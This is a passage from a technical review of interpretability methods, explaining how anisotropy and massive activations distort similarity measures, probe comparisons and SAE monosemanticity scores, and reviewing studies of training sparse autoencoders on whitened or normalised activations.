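With all coordinates included, the two larger Gemma models look far more consistent across languages than Qwen or Llama. Without the largest coordinate, all six models score between 0.64 and 0.68, and the difference between model families disappears. The languages still share a direction, since random vectors had cosines of at most 0.06 with the negation directions.

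If one coordinate holds a share s of the squared length of both vectors, with the same sign, then

raw cosine = s + (1 − s) × cosine of the rest

When the dominant coordinate accounts for 0.89 of each vector's squared length and the cosine over the remaining coordinates is 0.643, the raw cosine is 0.96, as measured in Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-3-1B, the dominant coordinate's share differs greatly between languages. A coordinate that is large in one vector and tiny in the other lowers the cosine because it adds length but contributes little to the dot product.

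Centring would not have helped because, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out, a constant offset cancels when a steering vector is the difference between two averages. Gemma's huge coordinate remains after the subtraction because its average differs between negative and positive sentences.

Nguyen and colleagues also added or subtracted the directions during translation to insert or remove a negation. In the two larger Gemma models, this worked on at least 83% of test sentences in every language. Setting the huge coordinate to zero changed the success rate by about half a percentage point on average and by at most 4 points, so it had almost no effect on negation even though it dominated the cosine. However, the researchers then rescaled the shortened vector to its original length. This roughly tripled the other coordinates in the larger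 models and could have hidden a small drop in the success rate.

### Word similarities near 1.000

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) represented each word by its average activation over tokens. In models that read from left to right, almost any two words had a cosine similarity near 1.000. The massive activation at the first position caused this ceiling effect, and excluding that position from the average removed it.

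Such a vector largely determines its average with a few ordinary tokens. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as those of three other, unrelated tokens, the cosine between two words' averages is 10,000/10,003, or 0.9997. Centring would fix this only if every word had the same number of tokens. Measured in lengths of an ordinary token's vector, the first token contributes 25 to an average over four tokens and 20 to an average over five, while the ordinary tokens together contribute only about 0.4, so words would group by their number of tokens after centring.

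Excluding the first token made meaningful comparisons possible but didn't remove all the anisotropy. At layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, the baseline cosine similarity for word pairs was 0.805, so the shared mean's squared length was about four times the total variance. Synonym pairs averaged 0.689, which is below that baseline. In Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B, related words, such as those that share a topic, were reliably more similar than the baseline at every tested layer. Synonyms were reliably more similar at every tested layer only in Mistral-7B.

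### Similarity between models

Cárdenas Piepereit also compared how different models arrange the same words. A common score for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of X and Y are the centred activations of the same words in two models, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Procrustes analysis instead looks for the rotation that best maps one set of points onto the other. Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment measures how many of a word's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The table compares the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, both trained and with random weights.

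| Weights | Mutual nearest neighbours | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Random | 0.05–0.06 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 |

Training makes the models less alike according to CKA and Procrustes, but more alike according to the neighbour score. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few dimensions with very large activations in the trained models. This explanation is consistent with the trained models' low scores. When one direction dominates each model, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the words' positions along the two dominant directions, which would average about 0.02 for 48 words with unrelated positions.

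The high CKA values for untrained models probably arise instead because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so after centring they form nearly the same simplex in any model. Two unrelated sets of 48 random vectors with 800 coordinates each would have a CKA of about 0.94. The study used 24 word pairs, too few for CKA to separate shared meaning from this effect.

The choice of score affected one of the study's conclusions. Architecture seemed to matter under CKA, which was 0.16–0.42 among the three left-to-right models but at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. The neighbour scores for these two groups of pairs overlapped (0.19–0.43 and 0.10–0.40), so it remained unclear whether architecture mattered. Cárdenas Piepereit switched to the neighbour score after seeing the problem with CKA. The untrained comparison could be run for only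 one pair of models.

Corrections can also reveal agreement, as when Picozzi subtracted each model's vocabulary mean.

### Scores for SAE features

An SAE feature is called monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. One way to score this is to collect the images that activate a feature, embed them with a separate encoder and average their pairwise cosine similarities. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, tested how this score depends on the encoder. They trained SAEs on three vision models and scored them using each model as the encoder.

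Random pairs of images had a mean cosine of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. Monosemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. By the formula for a shared mean, the same feature and images would score about 0.66 with CLIP and 0.35 with DINOv3 if the images had a centred cosine of 0.3 in both models.

For each pair of images, Filus and Pokuciński replaced the cosine with the number of SAE features active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. This made the SAEs from the three vision models look more alike. The resulting score correlated above 0.75 with the cosine score in 16 of 18 SAEs for DINOv3, but the correlation was less consistent for CLIP, ranging from 0.22 to 0.90.

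To see which score was more useful, they deleted the features most important for recognising a class and measured the loss of accuracy. With four features deleted, the set-based score had a correlation of 0.86 with that loss for CLIP, compared with 0.65 for the cosine score. The cosine score correlated more strongly for DINOv3 (0.89 against 0.88) and BLIP2 (0.75 against 0.62). Each correlation was computed from only 18 SAEs, so the differences are uncertain.

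A shared mean doesn't easily explain the cosine score's weaker result for CLIP. Within one encoder, a shared mean adds roughly the same constant to every score and shrinks the differences by roughly the same factor, which leaves correlations nearly unchanged. Centring the embeddings would be a simpler way to make scores comparable between encoders. The set-based score also has a similar problem, since features active on most images would make nearly every pair overlap.

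### Sentence meaning under three measures

In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) compared cosine, Euclidean distance and Mahalanobis distance (Euclidean distance after whitening) on the same 1,200 sentences. The sentences are in five languages and describe 40 properties, such as being hot, grouped into ten domains. If activations reflect meaning, sentences about the same property should be closest together, sentences about different properties in the same domain farther apart, and sentences from different domains farthest apart.

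The table shows in how many layers cosine similarity separated these three levels, before and after Godoy Ortiz centred the data and removed the top five principal components (eight for Pythia). It also shows how often, at a layer halfway through the model, a sentence's nearest neighbour among 40 candidates in another language described the same property. The chance rate for such a match is 2.5%.

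| Model | Ordered layers, raw | Ordered layers, corrected | Correct neighbour, raw | Correct neighbour, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0 of 33 | 7 of 33 | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 of 29 | 17 of 29 | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 of 37 | 28 of 37 | 34.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2 of 43 | 8 of 43 | 22.0% | 33.0% |

Raw cosine mostly grouped sentences by language, and the correction revealed grouping by meaning. Removing one to three components wasn't enough in any model, so centring alone would probably not have worked either. The result also depends on how many components are removed. Pythia had two ordered layers with four removed, none with five or six, and 15 with ten. The activations were averaged over all tokens, including the first, so some removed components may reflect massive activations and sentence length rather than language.

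Mahalanobis distance instead placed exact translations closest together, sentences about different properties next, and different descriptions of the same property farthest apart. With no components removed, this order held in 84 to 100% of layers. Godoy Ortiz concludes that a concept has a tight core surrounded by wide variation in how people express it, and explains that whitening shrinks the directions that separate concepts and stretches those that separate phrasings.

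The distances make the claim look less striking. Whitening 128 directions by the sample's own covariance fixes the root-mean-square distance over all pairs at √(2 × 128), or 16. After whitening, exact translations were 9.6 to 11.5 apart on average. Pairs such as "It has a very high temperature" and "You would burn yourself on it" averaged about 17, roughly as far apart as two random sentences.

Godoy Ortiz then estimated the covariance on separate sentences. The full order held in three of the four models when half of the properties were used for the covariance and the other half for the distances, but in none when five domains were used for each. Exact translations were closest in all 92 variations, but the full order held in only 41. When it failed, the overlap was small.

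A likely reason is that a covariance estimated on the same domains includes the differences between them, so whitening shrinks those differences. Whitening with a covariance from other domains shrinks them less. The finding that translations lie close together therefore seems reliable, but whether paraphrases lie farther apart than unrelated sentences depends on the data used for whitening.

### Truth directions that looked too different

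Anisotropy can also make the weight vectors of two linear probes look less similar than the scores they produce. A linear probe, such as one trained to tell true statements from false ones, scores an activation x by a weighted sum w·x. Researchers often compare the weights w of probes trained on different data and take a low cosine similarity to mean that the model represents truth in several separate ways.

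Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, then tested each probe on the other datasets. Plain cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by the covariance C of the test data explained 98%:

weighted cosine = uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu × vᵀCv)

The formula uses C, whereas the cosine between whitened activations uses C⁻¹. If whitening multiplies activations by W, the probe's weights must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of W to keep its scores the same, which replaces C⁻¹ with C.

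Suppose two probes have weights of +1 or −1 on each of 100 coordinates. Their weights match on one coordinate, which has standard deviation 10, and are unrelated on the other 99, which have standard deviation 0.1. Their plain cosine is about 0.01, but their weighted cosine is 0.99, because the 99 coordinates barely affect either probe's score. Ying and colleagues' data had an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so probes could differ along many directions with little effect on their scores.

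A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), repeated the test with other models and tasks. The table shows how much of the variation in transfer each cosine similarity explains.

| Model and task | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.441 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.723 | 0.976 |
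| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.057 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.530 | 0.935 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.656 | 0.994 |

The close fit is not very surprising, because uᵀCv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, which makes the weighted cosine the correlation between those scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the target task, so a probe whose scores correlate with it should do well there too. Plain cosine also ranks pairs better than its R² suggests, with a squared rank correlation of 0.75 in the first study, against 0.95 for the weighted version. Still, these results show that a low plain cosine between probes is poor evidence for separate notions of truth.

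The correction works less well for directions found by subtracting one average from another, as steering vectors usually are. R² fell to 0.79 with such a direction as the reference, and to 0.83 with the covariance within each class instead of the total covariance. The method also needs labelled data from the target task.

Whitening with C⁻¹ can also give unreliable results when the sample is small. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that the whitened cosine between two directions falls from 0.47 at the first layer to about −0.2 in later ones. The covariance came from 600 prompts, so at most 599 directions had any measured variance. Before inverting, the researchers added 0.001 to every variance, which gives each unmeasured direction a weight of 1,000. In a model with several thousand coordinates, those directions can dominate the result.

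### Corrections that changed little

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, had eight models pick related words from lists and used the answers to measure similarity between 5,000 nouns. They tested whether these choices helped predict the cosines between the same model's activations. With other predictors included, the regression explained 50.3% of the variance for raw activations and 58.7% for centred ones. The word choices added 0.4 percentage points without centring and 2.2 with it. Their contribution was positive in every model either way, so the conclusion held without centring, though the effect was very small.

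*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) whitened word vectors before running WEAT, a test for social bias. Whitening lowered the mean cosine in GPT-2 from 0.997 to nearly zero. That drop doesn't show the original bias scores were wrong, because the test subtracts one average cosine from another and divides by a standard deviation. If a shared mean turns every cosine into c + (1 − c) times its centred value, the subtraction removes c and the division cancels 1 − c. Whitening can still change the score by giving more weight to directions with low variance.

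Ait-Saada and Nadif reached a similar conclusion about text clustering in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (2023). They applied several transformations to text vectors and found that anisotropy had only a limited effect on cluster quality. A mean shared by all the vectors doesn't change the raw distances between them, so it can't affect k-means run on those distances.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | What it fixes | What it leaves | What it may erase |
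|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Shared mean | Dominant directions of variance | Whatever all the sampled texts have in common |
| Dropping coordinates | Known huge coordinates | A mean or variance spread over many coordinates | Anything those coordinates encode |
| Standardisation | Shared mean, unequal coordinate sizes | Dominant directions that cut across coordinates | Ordinary variation in a coordinate with massive activations |
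| Removing top components | Shared mean, dominant directions at any angle | Unequal variance in the remaining directions | Groups that lie along those directions, such as languages |
| Rank correlation | Extreme values in single coordinates | A pattern of high and low coordinates shared by all vectors | The size of differences between coordinates |
| Whitening, with centring | Shared mean, all unequal variances and correlations | Lopsidedness and multiple peaks | Which groups were closer together |

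Dropping a coordinate is the easiest correction to check, because the analyst can also remove that coordinate during an intervention, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Standardisation gave the best agreement with human ratings in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, but an analyst should first exclude tokens with massive activations. An analyst who removes components should test several numbers of them, because Pythia's results changed greatly between four and ten. Whitening is the most likely to create a spurious pattern, as the nonsense categories in Gemma's whitened unembedding showed, so the analyst should estimate the covariance from separate data and compare the result with a matched null.

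The right correction also depends on the metric. Steering studies, for example, often measure how closely individual activation differences align with the steering vector, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does with plain cosine. Centring the activations can't change that score, but a coordinate with very large values can. The score also depends on the number of examples, because the steering vector is the average of the differences. Even if ten differences of equal length were perpendicular to one another, each would have a cosine of 0.32 with their average.

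| Metric | Shared mean | One huge coordinate | Uneven covariance | Few points or many dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between activations | Raises it | Can dominate it | Widens chance variation | Little effect on the average |
| Euclidean distance and k-means | No effect | Dominates if it varies | Stretches clusters along dominant directions | Distances become more alike |
| Cosine between steering vectors | Cancels | Can raise or lower it | Favours dominant directions | Noisy averages lower it |
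| Plain cosine between probes | Little effect if the probe has a bias term | Can hide agreement | Can hide agreement | Noisy weights lower it |
| Cosine between SAE decoder vectors | Mostly absorbed by the SAE's bias | Affects the features that rebuild it | Partly inherited | Depends on dictionary size |
| Cosine-based monosemanticity | Raises it, by encoder | Can dominate it | Favours dominant directions | Noisy for rarely active features |
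| CKA | Removed by centring | Can dominate it | Favours dominant directions | Raises it, even for random vectors |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Matters only if cosine ranks the neighbours | Can change neighbours | Can change neighbours | Hubs and near-ties |
| Mahalanobis distance | No effect | Rescaled | Removed | Pushes all pairs towards equal distance |

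## Training experiments: sparse autoencoders on whitened or normalised activations

The corrections discussed so far change how analysts compare existing vectors. Researchers can also correct the activations before training an SAE, which may change the features it learns.

### What whitening changes in the training loss

An ordinary SAE minimises squared error, so it concentrates on directions with high variance. If fᵢ is the share of the variance along principal axis i that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the average error is

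λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …

If one axis has variance 100 and another has variance 1, reconstructing an extra tenth of each axis's variance lowers the loss by 10 on the first and by 0.1 on the second. An SAE that can use only a few features per token will use most of them to reconstruct the first axis.

After whitening, every axis has variance 1 and the error is f₁ + f₂ + …, so all axes count equally. The SAE encodes and decodes only whitened activations, so the researcher reverses the whitening before returning the SAE's output ŷ to the model, using x̂ = μ + W⁻¹ŷ, where μ is the mean and W is the whitening matrix.

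### Better probing, slightly worse reconstruction

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Saraswatula and Klindt compared SAEs trained with and without whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, in the same order in both conditions. They used ReLU SAEs, which penalise active features, and Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active (80 or 160). They estimated the covariance from about 20,000 activations for Pythia and 33,000 for Gemma. Both samples have at least 14 activations per coordinate, enough to avoid the false simplices that whitening produces in small samples.

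The scores come from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. One of these tests, sparse probing, measures how accurately a classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, using only the one or few SAE features that best predict it. Whitening raised this accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.81 in both types of SAE, removing about a fifth of the errors.

Another test measures how well SAE features can be used to remove spurious correlations from a classifier. For example, a classifier learns to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender always coincide. Researchers then delete the SAE features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained on balanced data. Whitening raised the score from 0.176 to 0.271 for ReLU SAEs but did not help Top-K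 SAEs in the same way. The ReLU gain is 54% in relative terms because the starting score was low, but only 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Whitening changes the size of the activations, which can change how many features are active in a ReLU SAE under a given sparsity penalty. Part of the gain may therefore come from a different level of sparsity. Comparing ReLU SAEs with equal numbers of active features would test this.

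The share of variance explained fell by about 0.04. Some drop is expected, because ordinary training, unlike whitened training, directly maximises this share.

### Activations with one dominant direction

Delisle and Tan tested whitening on models in which massive activations put most of the variance into the first principal component (PC1). They measured total reconstruction error and content error, the share of variance outside PC1 that the SAE fails to explain. They also trained SAEs on activations with PC1 removed, then added PC1 back to the output, a method they call bypass. The table gives both errors for SAEs with the same budget of 64 coefficients per token.

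| Model | Content error: standard | Whitened | Bypass | Total error: standard | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0.43% | 0.49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.9% | 0.91% | 0.95% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 4.4% | 4.9% |

The standard SAE for Qwen has almost no total error but fails to reconstruct a third of everything outside PC1. Whitening and bypass each reduce the error outside PC1 by almost two fifths. In the other three models, neither method changes this error much.

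The similar results for Qwen may arise because the procedure mostly shrinks PC1 in this model and is far from full whitening. To stabilise the whitening, Delisle and Tan added one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue. Qwen's 3,583 components other than PC1 share only about 0.12% of the variance, so the added constant is roughly 300 times their average eigenvalue. An average component then ends up with a variance of about 0.003 instead of 1.

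Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler correction, but it doesn't work for every model. It lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that a few words at the start of texts create the dominant component in the Pythia and Qwen families.

Bypass also affects which features recur when training starts from another random seed. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if the SAE trained from the other seed has a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to the feature's own is at least 0.7. Among the 50 features whose removal harms predictions most, bypass raised the shared proportion from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen and from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2. Across the whole dictionary, the proportion rose from 48% to 61% in Qwen and fell from 47% to 44% in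 GPT-2. The dominant direction therefore has a large effect on whether a few important features recur and a smaller, less consistent effect on the rest.

The training loss also determines how much of this direction enters the dictionary. A Top-K SAE can reconstruct PC1 from one feature or from several whose other components cancel, and the usual loss does not favour either solution. When Delisle and Tan penalised the size of feature values in GPT-2, 95% of the 50 most important features became shared, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. But the number of decoder vectors with a moderate absolute cosine to PC1 (0.1 to 0.55) rose from 65 to about 1,300, out of 3,072. The activations were the same, so their covariance alone does not determine the geometry of the decoder vectors.

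### Selecting features by direction instead of length

An ordinary SAE scores a feature by the dot product of its encoder vector with the activation, so lengthening the activation raises every positive score. An activation of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 to a feature scores 2, while one of length 4 with a cosine of 0.4 scores only 1.6, even though its direction matches the feature better.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is the wrong score for most modern transformers, because each attention and MLP block normalises its input and so discards the activation's length. In a direct test, swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. They replaced the dot product with

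score = eᵇ × ‖x‖ᵃ × cos(x, w) + bias

where training sets a and b. With a = 0 the score depends only on direction, and with a = 1 it is the usual dot product up to a constant factor. Starting from 0, a reached about 0.26 when all features shared one value. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. The start at 0 favours low values, so the result would be stronger if training from a = 1 also ended there.

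At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the new score raised sparse-probing accuracy with a single feature from 0.667 to 0.813. Both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance. Naihin and Stambler then matched features across the two dictionaries that had similar decoder vectors and fired on the same tokens. They found 8,661 matches, which left 55,789 features that only the standard SAE had. The quarter of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for 86% of these unmatched features' activations. When the probes could use only matched features, the accuracy gap between the two SAEs shrank from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

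They conclude that the standard SAE uses most of its dictionary to detect length and leaves many concepts unlearned, but one of their own experiments supports a milder conclusion. When they kept the weights of trained SAEs unchanged and computed the features with the other score, probing accuracy moved to the level of that score. The standard dictionary therefore seems to contain many useful directions, but the dot product activates them on the wrong tokens. The matching procedure would miss such features because it requires similar firing as well as similar direction. So the 55,789 unmatched features don't show that the two sets of decoder vectors differ by that much.

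The reconstruction figures for long tokens are also hard to reconcile with the overall explained variance of 0.77. For the longest quarter of tokens, Naihin and Stambler report an explained variance of −184, which means the error is 185 times the variance within that quarter. Both figures can be correct only if the variance within the quarter is at most about 0.5% of the total. The paper attributes the mismatch to small variance within the quarter, but the longest tokens would then have to be nearly identical.

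The probing gain was smaller in Gemma-2-2B (3.4 points) and disappeared in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, such as Pythia-2.8B. For sentiment, the standard SAE did better by 3.5 points. Language models judged about a fifth of the features interpretable whichever score the SAE used.

### Starting features inside the active subspace

A feature can also be wasted if it starts in a direction in which the activations vary little. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after they are scaled to sum to one. (The singular values are the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, up to a constant.) The effective rank was about 60% of the number of coordinates for attention outputs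 and about 90% for the residual stream.

The 90% figure is compatible with reports that one component holds most of the residual stream's variance. Wang and colleagues exclude activations with extremely large norms, and effective rank uses the square roots of the variances, which makes the remaining differences between directions look smaller. For example, if one of 1,000 directions holds 97% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.06 but the effective rank is about 530.

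In published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, layers with lower effective rank had more dead features. A plausible reason is that a feature's random starting direction lies partly outside the subspace the activations occupy, so the feature scores low, rarely ranks among the top k, and receives no gradient while inactive. Wang and colleagues therefore projected the starting decoder vectors onto the directions with the largest singular values and used the same vectors for the encoder.

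The main result, a fall in dead features from 87% to below 1%, comes from SAEs with a million features and used both this starting point and a different optimiser, SparseAdam. Ordinary Adam averages over past gradients, so it keeps moving a feature for some time after it stops firing, while SparseAdam updates only the features that have just received a gradient. At that size, the new starting point alone still left many features dead, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of geometry. Wang and colleagues also say that the causal link between low rank and dead features is unresolved. The new starting point brought only marginal gains where activations weren't clearly low-rank, as is usually the case in the residual stream.

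The result still matters for cluster analyses. If 87% of a million features are dead, training has barely shaped the directions of 870,000 decoder vectors, and these can hide any clusters among the live features.

### Whether whitening amplifies noise

Whitening gives every direction equal weight, which is useful only if the weak directions contain something worth learning. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that plain whitening can amplify weak directions too much. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), whitening lowered a cosine-distance stability score from 0.98 to 0.50. That drop is consistent with amplified noise, but whitening also makes all pairwise distances more similar, which could lower the score even without noise.

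A language model's activations contain no measurement noise apart from rounding, so "noise" here has to mean variation that later layers ignore. Low variance is a poor indicator of such noise. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, for instance, the information about a text's language lay in the last 2% of the variance.

Wang and colleagues checked this more directly by keeping only the strongest components of an activation in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measuring how much of the model's predictive performance returned. Recovering 99% of it took 39% of the components for attention outputs but 97% for the residual stream. Most of the weak directions in attention outputs are therefore nearly irrelevant to the predictions, and whitening would make them account for more than half of the training loss. The risk looks smaller in the residual stream, where the weak directions matter at least collectively.

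A dictionary could get better sparse-probing scores and still contain thousands of features for irrelevant variation, because the test picks only the best features for each concept.

### Effects on clusters of decoder vectors

None of these studies clustered decoder vectors, and apparently no one has published a comparison of clusters in SAEs trained on raw and whitened activations. The mathematics does allow a prediction about the lobes of code and prose features that Li and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. One broad direction could produce these lobes if every code feature had a small component along the difference between the average activations on code and prose.

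Whitening would make that component much smaller. After whitening, the averages of two equally common groups are at most 2 apart, so each is at most 1 from the overall mean, while a typical activation has length √2,304, or 48. If 41 roughly perpendicular features of equal size reconstruct an activation, each has a value of about 7.5. To produce an average offset of 1, each feature's decoder vector needs a component of only 1/(41 × 7.5), or about 0.003, in the direction of the offset. Random decoder vectors have components of about 0.02 in any direction, so clustering by cosine would not detect the offset. If the lobes also appeared in an SAE trained on whitened activations, this one direction could not explain them.

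Massive activations are already an unlikely explanation for those lobes. Delisle and Tan excluded start tokens when they evaluated a published SAE with the same layer, size and sparsity as the one Li and colleagues used. The SAE's total and content errors imply that PC1 held only about a fifth of the variance.

A comparison of decoder vectors would have to specify whether cosines are measured in the whitened or the original space. Reversing the whitening multiplies each decoder vector by W⁻¹, which stretches it along the dominant directions. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance, as it does in the middle of GPT-2, even vectors oriented randomly in the whitened space would mostly line up with PC1 in the original space. About half would have a cosine above 0.97 with PC1 or its opposite, and a clustering algorithm would find two tight groups that are absent in the whitened space.

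The number of available dimensions also affects how autoencoders arrange features. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, varying the number of dimensions while keeping the covariance the same. With fewer than six dimensions, the learned vectors also formed a circle. With six to ten, the ReLU autoencoders arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 the vectors were perpendicular. SAEs usually have more features than their input has coordinates, so these results don't show which arrangement whitening would favour.

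A direct test would be to train several SAEs on raw activations and several on whitened ones, because about half of the features can differ between random seeds even with the same preprocessing. The analyst would then express all the decoder vectors in the same space and apply the covariance-matched test described earlier to each set.
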